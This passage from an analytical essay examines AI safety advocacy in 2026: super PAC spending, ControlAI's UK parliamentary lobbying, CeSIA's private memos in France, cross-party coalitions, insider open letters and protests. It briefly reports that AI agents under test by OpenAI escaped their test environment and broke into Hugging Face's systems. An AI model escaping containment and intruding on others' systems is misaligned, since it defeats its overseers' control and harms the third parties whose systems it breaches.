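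Money seems to have done little to change voters' minds about AI. Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race. Donations can still get donors a hearing from the winners, although even that is uncertain. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Before the election, Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which promotes stricter campaign finance rules, predicted in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) that the spending would pay off in the new Congress. The first serious vote on preemption will test his prediction.

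### Two AI lobbies?

The rival committees made the safety side look more like a lobby, at least to some of the people they were trying to influence. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in his race, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Scripps News described Public First Action as a second "A.I.-aligned" super PAC. Voters who followed the race closely could learn that one network wanted stricter rules and the other looser ones, but others could reasonably conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic were fighting over a seat in Congress.

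The structure of Public First Action made this worse. When someone gives money to the nonprofit and the nonprofit gives it to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing names only the nonprofit, so voters never learn whose money paid for the advertisement. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* (April 2026) that at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors other than Anthropic had reached the super PACs this way. Leading the Future's main super PAC named all its donors, but the group's nonprofit did not.

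Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top policy issue, but it declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who had given $500,000 openly, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is standard in Washington, but hiding donors doesn't help the AI safety field convince people that its motives are unusual. The criticism is also hard to dismiss as an industry attack, because Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.

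Anthropic's first donation raised a similar problem. For two months, neither the company nor Public First Action corrected reports that the $20 million would pay for campaign advertisements. Those reports made the network look like a match for Leading the Future. Anthropic did not explain that the money could not be used for campaign advertisements until Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political donations by government contractors. The restriction was also less strict than it sounds. Public First Action ran advertisements that praised a New Jersey congressman and asked viewers to phone him in support of AI safeguards, which can count as education because they do not tell anyone how to vote. A donation for education also frees other donors' money for elections.

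Leading the Future's visible wealth also hurt it. Brockman canceled a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested, and Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. When Bores conceded defeat in June, he blamed "a handful of oligarchs", although committees supporting him had spent far more than those oligarchs had.

Safety donors had a reasonable case for spending. Without a rival, Leading the Future could have threatened any legislator who supported regulation, and nobody would have offered to help that legislator keep their seat. Cohen said he gave to counteract the AI industry's political money. He gave his $500,000 directly to a super PAC under his own name, and five others, including two Anthropic employees, also gave directly under their own names. But the anonymous donors could have done the same without reducing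 the amount the super PACs had to spend.

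## Lobbying lawmakers in London and advising officials in Paris

The rival American super PAC networks spent tens of millions of dollars to influence one Congress. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to ban superintelligence, began lobbying the British Parliament in late 2024 with about three full-time policy advisers and no contacts there. In Paris, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) has similar fears but spends little time on parliamentarians. It mostly writes private notes to the few officials it believes decide French AI policy.

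### How ControlAI recruits lawmakers

ControlAI started with short campaigns, including one around the Bletchley summit and one against deepfakes. Gabriel Alfour says these helped it to get funding before it could concentrate on extinction. A critic called the deepfake campaign misleading and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading. ControlAI now tells lawmakers plainly what it fears, and its method has five steps:

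1. An adviser emails an MP or a member of the House of Lords who has had no contact with ControlAI.

2. If the lawmaker agrees to meet, the adviser explains why superintelligent AI could cause human extinction and which laws might prevent it.

3. The adviser asks the lawmaker to sign a public statement. Signatories note that Nobel laureates, scientists and heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction a global priority. They welcome specialised AI, warn that superintelligence would "compromise national and global security", and ask Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

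4. ControlAI urges members of the public to write to their own MPs, using a tool on its website.

5. Supporters then get something to do in Parliament, such as opening a debate or proposing an amendment.

By February 2026 ControlAI had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers, and 112 supported the campaign. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post by lgonza and a colleague, gives the most detailed later figures. The two disclose that they belong to a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded, and that they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They count 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Of the supporters, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026)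 still gave the total as "more than 125", so recruitment seems to have slowed.

About 48.5% of the lawmakers who met ControlAI without already supporting it later signed. That is a high rate, though lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the email.

ControlAI says on its website that lawmakers support the campaign partly because they have received "thousands of messages from people like you". British subscribers to its mailing list have sent more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza estimates that these emails alone won over only five to ten lawmakers, or 4% to 8% of the campaign's supporters. Most of the rest signed after private conversations with professional staff. ControlAI's British campaign has therefore been mainly insider work, although, unusually, its demands and its supporters' names are public.

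### What a signature is worth

One critic of Alfour's claims counted only 35 of the House of Commons' 650 MPs among the 112 supporters. The critic looked up five of them at random and found that just one, Ben Lake, had spoken about the dangers of superintelligence. In the same month, 33 MPs signed a motion about chatbots that mislead or harm their users, so a few dozen MPs will apparently sign many things that are critical of AI.

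Alfour replied that the critic had missed the point. Policy experts had warned him that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction, but more than a hundred then put their names to it. His reply is a fair answer to those experts, but not to the objection that lawmakers give up almost nothing by signing.

To judge whether 125 was a good result, lgonza compared the campaign with eight others. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, won the support of 246 MPs and peers in about five and a half years, or roughly 45 a year. ControlAI's 125 in 16 months is about 94 a year. Zero Hour's total leaves out the devolved legislatures, and without them ControlAI's rate is about 70 a year, still faster. But Zero Hour asks lawmakers to back a particular bill, while ControlAI's statement doesn't name one. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union,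 signed up 87 MPs in a year, nearly twice as many MPs as ControlAI had after 16 months, though its cause was already popular.

The Big Ask, run by Friends of the Earth from 2005, was the most successful of the eight. It led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, which lgonza describes as the world's first binding national climate law. More than 400 MPs signed its motion, but about 200,000 people had also written to their MPs, and over a hundred organisations had joined the coalition. ControlAI does not yet have comparable support from the public or other organisations.

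Signing the British statement also commits lawmakers to less than ControlAI wants, so the 125 supporters do not necessarily favour a ban. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. The British statement mentions regulation but no ban, although the group's Canadian statement includes a call for prohibition. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the House of Lords and a leading figure in the campaign, told Ahmed that success for her would include "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI, as well as guardrails and official recognition of the threat.

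### Debates, an amendment and a bill

The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that reprints the official record, Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened the first debate by asking about a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The House of Lords Library wrote a briefing for the occasion, so peers who had never met ControlAI could read an official introduction to the subject.

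On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. He and Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, thanked ControlAI for its support, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). A bishop spoke in favour of the moratorium. According to Hersey's *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (2026), a minister replied that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a leader in developing and deploying AI. Five days later Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence to arrive, and the government's spokesman in the Lords said that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030.

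These exchanges put ministers' views on record but changed no policy. The critic who had looked up the five MPs was unimpressed because the Lords discuss several subjects every working day and have limited power.

In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, and 11 colleagues from three parties proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, which ControlAI helped to draft. The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened national security, critical infrastructure or many lives. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, took up the idea in the Lords in September, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government rejected it.

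The subject became much more urgent in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had written to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" the authorities.

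That definition depends on what a system can do, so it won't soon go out of date as a technical threshold would. But it may be impossible to know whether a system meets the definition until someone has built it. The bill would therefore also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to superintelligence. In practice, most of the regulation would probably apply to precursors, and companies would probably fight hardest over what counts as one.

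Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The letter is better evidence of commitment than the original statement because its signatories endorsed a specific bill that the government had already declined to support. It also lends some support to Alfour's hope of leading lawmakers towards stronger commitments. But serving ministers, who have the most power over the outcome, did not sign, since they cannot publicly oppose government policy and keep their jobs.

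The government's update on AI policy, published the day before Sobel introduced his bill, listed no frontier AI bill. Ministers were only "exploring" narrower action on national security, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. On 14 September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law, citing threats to human rights. This was a broader demand than ControlAI's. A month after the bill was introduced, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still struggling to agree on how far any rules should go.

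The bill's second reading, normally its first full debate, was due on 13 November. But Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* explains that bills from individual members rarely become law and mainly serve to pressure the government. Sobel argued that his bill would "compel the government to reckon with the threats".

### The prime minister's change of tone

On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, he promised to set up and chair a cabinet committee on AI, and to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and the use of AI for good. The September letter had asked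 him to use the G20 presidency for an agreement, so its signatories got something close to one of their requests. They did not get the ban, and the announcement named no law to regulate frontier AI companies.

ControlAI deserves some credit for making the subject discussable in Parliament, but Burnham had more immediate reasons to speak. A cyberattack, apparently assisted by AI, had just forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also reports him saying it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown more prominent since he took office in July. ControlAI had been briefing lawmakers for about 20 months by then. A sudden rise after July fits the summer's accidents better than a steady programme of meetings, although the meetings may have prepared some MPs to react.

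Burnham relied mainly on a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, which warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute is usually counted among the successes of insider work, and Alfour had complained that its report on AI trends left out extinction. Yet the prime minister was willing to read this cautious official body's warning aloud. ControlAI's supporters had called for action for months without getting him to read out such a warning.

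### CeSIA's private notes

CeSIA estimates that 70% of its work consists of private memos and letters, each addressed to one policymaker. Its co-founder admits that the website, which exists partly to build credentials, gives little idea of the staff's daily work. He used to arrive at meetings with a prepared speech about the dangers, an approach he calls the "bazooka". He still thinks it can work in a parliament, where a bad meeting with one member leaves hundreds of others to try. When only a few officials matter, he prefers to be their "useful assistant".

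A typical note tells an official that a measure is safe to propose because another official document already uses the same wording. A proposal to ban superintelligence would be hard to present this way.

The clearest example of what the method can achieve is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a list of questions for AI companies to answer in public. The G7 countries began it, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, now runs it. CeSIA says it got two subjects added: how companies protect whistleblowers, and the threshold at which a severe risk would become unreasonable unless they reduced it.

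Such questions do not oblige a company to protect anyone, but if it claims to protect whistleblowers, its employees and journalists can check whether it does. A blank or evasive answer would also be informative. CeSIA also works on the EU code of practice, which hundreds of other participants helped draft, and does not claim credit for any of its clauses.

CeSIA measures its success mainly by counting how many of its recommendations appear in official documents. This is more demanding than counting meetings, but it can't separate CeSIA's contribution from everyone else's. If five organisations and two civil servants all suggest a question about whistleblowers, and the question then appears in an official document, all seven can truthfully say that officials adopted their recommendation, though the question might have appeared without any one of them.

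Someone who works closely with French AI policy raised a related objection, doubting that CeSIA's actions had led to some of the results for which it claimed partial credit. CeSIA's co-founder agreed that a list of important insider achievements could be read as flattering his organisation, and edited it to make clear that CeSIA had not been in the room for the vast majority of them. This honest correction came only because a knowledgeable reader had seen a public essay.

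### The poll and the public appeal

To reassure political advisers, CeSIA cites an OpinionWay poll in which French supporters of "red lines" for AI outnumbered opponents by nine to one, with support across the political parties. Red lines are things that AI systems must never do or be used for.

A poll suits this kind of reassurance because an adviser only needs to know that the measure won't anger voters. A nine-to-one result is strong evidence of that if the question was fair, but much weaker evidence that voters would notice if the government did nothing. CeSIA had an interest in the result, and the competing polls on California's SB 1047 give officials another reason to ask for the exact wording.

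CeSIA's co-founder also initiated the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which was launched at the United Nations in September 2025. It was an ordinary public campaign, in which scientists, former heads of government and Nobel laureates signed a published appeal for governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has since set up a working group on the subject, and CeSIA says it contributed to a draft's section on how AI systems behave. The appeal probably helps with private work too, because an official who raises red lines can now cite its eminent supporters. But if governments agree on Burnham's compact at the G20 summit in November 2027, it would come almost a year after the appeal's deadline.

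### How much the constitutions explain

CeSIA's co-founder thinks that each organisation has mostly chosen the right method for its country. British MPs can bring down a prime minister, and some of the backbenchers whom ControlAI briefs may later become ministers. In France, voters elect the president directly, and the president appoints a prime minister who need not sit in parliament. He therefore argues that one well-briefed ministerial adviser is worth far more than one randomly chosen French legislator. But if he had three times the staff, he would put a third of them on work like ControlAI's, because legislators are useful for open letters, committee questions and political cover.

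The theory explains much about Paris but is less convincing about London, where the AI industry also concentrates its lobbying on the executive. According to lgonza, British ministers held at least 530 documented meetings on AI with industry and its supporters between October 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, while all groups from outside the industry had 28 in total. Companies that could afford to lobby anyone chose ministers, which suggests that ministers decide most AI policy in Britain too. The failure of the shutdown amendment and the government's refusal to back Sobel's bill also suggest this.

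A small group without contacts may turn to backbenchers partly because they will agree to see it. ControlAI has also briefed the prime minister's office and presented its draft bill there, so it doesn't regard Parliament as the only route. It uses much the same method in the United States, Canada and Germany, whose constitutions differ widely. In Canada, one member of staff met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and committees then held several hearings on the risks of superintelligence. ControlAI's choice of method seems to stem more from its belief that politicians have simply not heard the argument, and CeSIA's from its belief that a few officials have to trust the person making it.

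### What outsiders can find out

Anyone can read ControlAI's statement, see who signed it and compare the draft bill on its website with the one before Parliament. Lawmakers have thanked the group in the official record, and *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, states that ControlAI drew up the bill. Outsiders still can't hear what the group's advisers say in briefings, but because the list of names is public, a sceptic could check ControlAI's claims online.

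Readers of the OECD's questions for companies, on the other hand, can't tell that CeSIA suggested any of them. If a French minister adopts a sentence from a CeSIA memo, voters can hold the minister responsible for the policy, but they won't know that a nonprofit worried about AI catastrophe wrote it. Even CeSIA's sceptic, who had experience of the same policy circles, could say only that its influence seemed unlikely.

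CeSIA could narrow this gap by releasing each note after the official document it was meant to influence is published. Officials would still get confidential advice while making up their minds. Some would dislike the practice, because part of the appeal of a private memo is that they can present its ideas as their own.

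## Open letters, protests and left-right coalitions

ControlAI and CeSIA mostly talk to officeholders and their advisers. From late 2025, American AI safety groups also looked for allies among unions, churches, parents' groups and the populist right. They hoped legislators who could ignore a few researchers would find it harder to ignore teachers and evangelicals who wanted the same thing.

### A ban until the public agrees

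On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Superintelligence Statement with more than 700 signatories, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and there was "strong public buy-in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists some of the less likely names, including Prince Harry, the right-wing broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama.

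The condition about the public went further than the 2023 pause letter, whose signatories had complained about unelected technology leaders but had not called for public consent. Under the new statement, the public could refuse superintelligence even after scientists had learned to control it. That is a good answer to the charge that a small circle of experts wants to decide for everyone.

But the statement does not define buy-in. A poll, a referendum and a legislative vote could produce different results, and a poll's result can depend heavily on its wording, as it did with SB 1047. It is also unclear whether Americans could consent on behalf of everyone else.

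### The meeting in New Orleans

The institute then agreed a longer programme with its new allies. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how about 90 people gathered in a New Orleans hotel in January 2026 without knowing who else would be there. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, had invited many of them. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants share what was said but not who said it.

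The guest list is less secret than the press coverage suggested. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a Future of Life Institute web page for the meeting, gives participants' names and employers. They came from many organizations, including the conservative Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. One was Joann Bogard, whose 15-year-old son died in 2019 after trying a "choking challenge" that had spread on social media. Katja Grace, Holly Elmore and MIRI's Nate Soares are also on the list. At least seven of those listed worked for religious groups and at least a dozen for the Future of Life Institute, but only one worked for a union body.

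The guests agreed quickly, and even the least popular principle won 94% approval, so only about five people in a room of 90 can have withheld theirs. However, the organisers had chosen the guests and prepared the text. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, says the coalition wrote the declaration in several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. The principles on the institute's event page match the published ones almost word for word, which suggests that the guests changed little, unless the institute updated the page afterwards.

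The institute also made agreement easier by inviting nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who runs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that companies end up dominating such meetings because of their size and money. The institute had invited people from the industry in 2017, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind endorsed its 23 principles for AI research. Aguirre, another co-founder, said that former colleagues now ran companies racing one another.

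### Thirty-three principles

The institute published the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on 4 March 2026. It has 33 principles under five headings. Because the discussions were confidential, the last column of this table matches principles with groups' known concerns rather than showing who proposed them.

| Heading | Principles | Examples | Groups with this concern |
|---|---|---|---|
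| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | No superintelligence for now; an off-switch; no systems that copy or improve themselves on their own | AI safety groups |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No monopolies or bailouts; shared prosperity; democratic support for major changes to work | Unions, progressives, right-wing populists |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | No exploiting children's attachment to chatbots; testing chatbots for effects on suicidal thoughts | Parents' groups, churches |
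| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; freedom of speech and religion; control over personal data | Churches, conservatives, civil liberties groups |
| Company accountability | 7 | Legal liability for developers; independent safety standards; no undue influence over rules | Most of the coalition |

The safety groups benefited from this. Their principles come first, and the ban on superintelligence repeats the October statement's two conditions. One liability principle would address both their concern and the parents' by imposing criminal penalties on executives responsible for banned products aimed at children or for systems "causing catastrophic harm". Parents who defend that principle in a legislature will also be defending the penalties for catastrophic harm.

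The Future of Life Institute listed human extinction among the dangers when it announced the October statement, but the word "extinction" does not appear in the March declaration. The declaration's preamble warns instead of a "race to replace" people as workers, carers and companions. The coalition therefore kept the safety field's main demand, a ban, but left out the main reason for it. This makes sense as persuasion, since extinction had ranked last among the public's worries about AI in Seismic's polling. But a politician who reads only the declaration will not learn why anyone thinks the ban is urgent, and may treat it as just one of 33 requests.

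The text also leaves out how any of this would happen. It mentions no bill, deadline or regulator, and doesn't call for an international agreement, which MIRI considers essential. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's show, told Nguyen that the guests had agreed AI alone should not control lethal autonomous weapons, but the published text mentions only weapons of mass destruction. It also omits discrimination, the issue rights groups campaigned on in Brussels, and data centres, which were already provoking local protests.

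The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is linked to the main American union federation, endorsed "the spirit" of the principles but added its own statement. It wanted work to be central to any debate about AI, and listed eight policies, including stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research. None of these is among the 33 principles. It also warned against conceding that the adoption of AI is inevitable. The coalition's influence depends on whom it can claim to represent, but the Future of Life Institute first told The Verge, incorrectly, that the federation itself had signed. The article was later corrected.

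Even so, the endorsement marks a change. In 2023 the AFL-CIO signed the open letter that dismissed existential risk as remote speculation that was distracting governments at Bletchley. Three years later, its technology institute broadly supported a text that would ban superintelligence.

The declaration had 908 individual and 313 organisational signatories by November 2026. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, expected such breadth to make lawmakers nervous in a way that her union alone could not. There is some evidence that allies help the institute gain access to officials. Five days after the launch, the institute's news page announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had told state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. This changes what a government does, but it concerns chatbots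 and families, not superintelligence. The clearest case of left and right changing a vote together was the Senate's rejection of a federal ban on state AI laws. That came eight months before the declaration, from groups with no shared programme.

### The Pro-Human AI Coalition and Humans First

Two organisations tried to turn this mood into permanent work. The Pro-Human AI Coalition includes more than 50 organisations from four continents. Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt, the businessman behind Project Liberty, which campaigns for people to control their own data. The Future of Life Institute and Project Liberty sit on its steering committee with the Omidyar Network, the investment group Ergo Impact and Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Several of these have money to give, but a seat on the committee doesn't prove that an organisation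 funds the coalition.

The coalition has five areas of work: coordinating policy, designing AI systems, helping countries other than the United States and China work together, testing messages, and creating demand for better products. None is specifically about superintelligence or extinction. The design work could cause trouble for the safety field, because the coalition wants AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair", while many safety researchers fear that anyone could strip the safeguards from an openly released powerful model.

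Humans First was meant to be a mass movement. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* traces it to talks in the summer of 2025 between Allen and the leaders of the Center for AI Safety. In January 2026 the center's managing director and a colleague incorporated what became Humans First. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that the center also lent the group money, to be repaid from later donations. Alexander McCoy led the group's left-wing coalition, and Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump, led its right-wing one. The group's main campaign asked politicians to refuse money from AI companies and their investors.

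About 75 people came to the group's meeting in a Manhattan church annex in March, including MAGA conservatives, environmentalists, engineers from AI companies and neighbours worried about electricity prices. Half an hour after the meeting began, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called the group "a censorship power play" in a post that drew more than 21 million views. He was sharing *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a Dossier essay in which the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel accused effective altruists of building a fake grassroots movement to infiltrate the right.

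Schachtel was right about the origins of Humans First. Jeremy Ornstein, who opened the group's church meeting, appears on the New Orleans list as a strategist for the Center for AI Safety. Schachtel also complained that the group's website did not mention its founders. But nothing shows that the 75 people in the church were paid or pretending, and Allen had criticised AI on Bannon's show for years. Allen told NBC News, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged." The center replied that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better", but did not address why the website left out the founders.

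Humans First stopped being a cross-party group a month after the church meeting, when it announced that it was now an organisation, led by Kremer, of "grassroots conservatives" who wanted an "America First" AI policy, according to Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. The timing suggests that the attacks contributed, though running two hostile camps from one small office would have been difficult anyway. Even after this change, when Humans First planned simultaneous protests against data centres in more than a dozen cities, The Daily Wire still accused it of posing as conservative while using a left-wing network to organise them.

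This is the best support so far for Anton Leicht's warning about astroturfing. A safety organisation started a popular movement, opponents exposed the connection, and the movement changed its form within weeks. The support is only partial because there is no sign that legislators gave the group's demands less weight after learning who founded it. The center could have greatly weakened the attack by putting its name and the loan on the website from the first day.

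In these two organisations, extinction risk became less prominent as the allies moved from principles to practical work. The declaration kept the ban on superintelligence, but the Pro-Human AI Coalition did not specifically include it in its areas of work, and Humans First campaigned about political donations and data centres. McCoy had defended this approach in comments to Transformer, calling jobs, surveillance and data centres "symptoms" of unaccountable power and arguing that safety researchers were worried about the same underlying problem. He may be right about the cause, but stopping a data centre in one town may not make frontier models any safer, because the company can build elsewhere.

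### Insiders go public

On 28 July 2026, people inside the companies published their own open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day and more than 1,200 by the next. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists among the signatories Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

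The signatories feared that AI systems would soon do most of the work of designing their successors, and that progress would then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. The letter appeared soon after the Hugging Face break-in, which made the fear much easier to explain.

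Readers disagreed sharply about the letter's value. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* called it the most important open letter in years. The AI Daily Brief, another newsletter, found merit in accusations of regulatory capture, virtue signalling and naivety about China, but saw the disagreement as a hopeful sign. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The signatories had partly anticipated this objection by asking for an international effort and admitting that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

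The suspicion that large companies wanted protection from smaller rivals is hard to assess, because the letter proposes no licence, threshold or fee that could favour anyone. Any such advantage would come later, from how the tools are designed.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made a more damaging objection: "It is their company. They could just stop." A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, but the chief executives and founders who signed could have promised to pause if every other leading company did the same. They would have had to act on that promise only if their rivals joined in. The letter contains no such promise, although protesters had asked for exactly that outside Anthropic's office four months earlier.

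The companies' endorsement gave the letter weight in Washington but also made signing safer. Some of the employees who backed SB 1047 in 2024 contradicted their own employer, whereas most of the 2026 signatories at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with theirs. The signatures from Meta are better evidence of conviction, since Mark Zuckerberg complained on the day of the letter that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

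The letter influenced what politicians and executives said. Congressman Ted Lieu linked it to a proposed "kill switch" bill, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since publicly backed pacing, as the careers charity 80,000 Hours points out in an appeal to its readers. But the letter has not yet given anyone the means to slow down the industry, and neither has the accord that several of the same companies signed at the White House in September.

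### Creators and their subscribers

On 3 October 2026 a group called Team Human began asking online viewers to sign a statement that AI "is moving faster than our ability to control it" and to call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety, which supports the campaign and will deliver the signatures to legislators, says the participating video creators have more than 300 million subscribers between them.

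The subscriber figure is only an upper limit on the audience, since many people follow several of these creators and few watch every video. The statement calls only for an international slowdown, which makes it closer to what MIRI wants than the Pro-Human AI Declaration is. Effective altruists had once argued that mass media would strip an idea of its nuance, and the statement is simple, but the message lost little in reaching this audience. A single organisation with a clear aim, working through people who already have an audience, didn't have to negotiate the text with 90 others.

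The center also lost some control over the message when it invited people to use their own words. It co-organised a songwriting contest about life with AI, and the winning entry was a folk song about what people lose when machines make art. A song about loss of control came third.

The effect of a delivered petition is harder to predict. According to 80,000 Hours, more than 90% of US congressional staff surveyed said that a constituent's visit or personal email would help sway an undecided member, while identical messages have much less influence. If low salience is the main obstacle, as the charity believes, a viewer who phones a congressional office after watching a video helps the campaign far more than one who clicks on a link.

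### A small march and a violent attack

Street protests about AI safety have stayed small. In March 2026, a march called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco, mostly men and nearly all of them white, according to Transformer. Elmore and Soares spoke. The marchers demanded that chief executives commit to a pause if everyone else did. Some of the signs were hard for a passer-by to follow, such as one with a wish that the companies' chips would "chip and shatter".

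The organiser, Michaël Trazzi, had spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025. He told Transformer that a brief PauseAI protest had left him frustrated, and that pressing a company meant coming every day and "actually being annoying". Elmore explains the low turnout differently, saying that people who really understand AI safety tend not to like protesting. If she is right, protests will grow only by attracting people from outside the field, who will bring other grievances. No AI company has announced a pause in response to the march or the hunger strikes.

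On 10 April, between three and four in the morning, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. His backpack reportedly contained a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years on PauseAI's public chat server. Within 48 hours police arrested two more people over shots fired at the same house, but the pair reportedly had no connection with him.

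PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". It had faced a similar problem in late 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by someone from another group, Stop AI. Both groups condemned violence then too. PauseAI doesn't allow its members to do anything illegal, but that rule doesn't cover everyone who can join a public chat server.

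Many people outside the field reacted very differently from PauseAI. Some joked about the attack on social media under their real names, and one asked where to contribute to the suspect's bail. Transformer's writer argued that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning about extinction before building a movement that could channel people's anger into politics. She pointed out that decades of frightening talk about the climate had not produced comparable violence against oil executives. Her explanation is plausible, but one attack is too little evidence for it, and a larger movement would also contain more people its leaders don't know.

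The attack gave opponents the kind of material Leicht had feared, but some politicians were still willing to support AI safety. Five months later, dozens of British parliamentarians endorsed ControlAI's bill.

### Do radicals help moderates?

The climate movement has so far provided better evidence about radical flanks than AI protest has. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by the sociologist Brent Simpson and two colleagues, reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate. Participants read about a moderate group and another faction of the same movement. They supported the moderates more if the other faction used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The description of the moderates did not change, so they apparently looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical aims without radical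 tactics did not have this effect.

Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 British adults before and after the protest group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group that had taken no part. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. This rise was small, and the study had no comparison group that missed the news, so other events in those weeks may have contributed.

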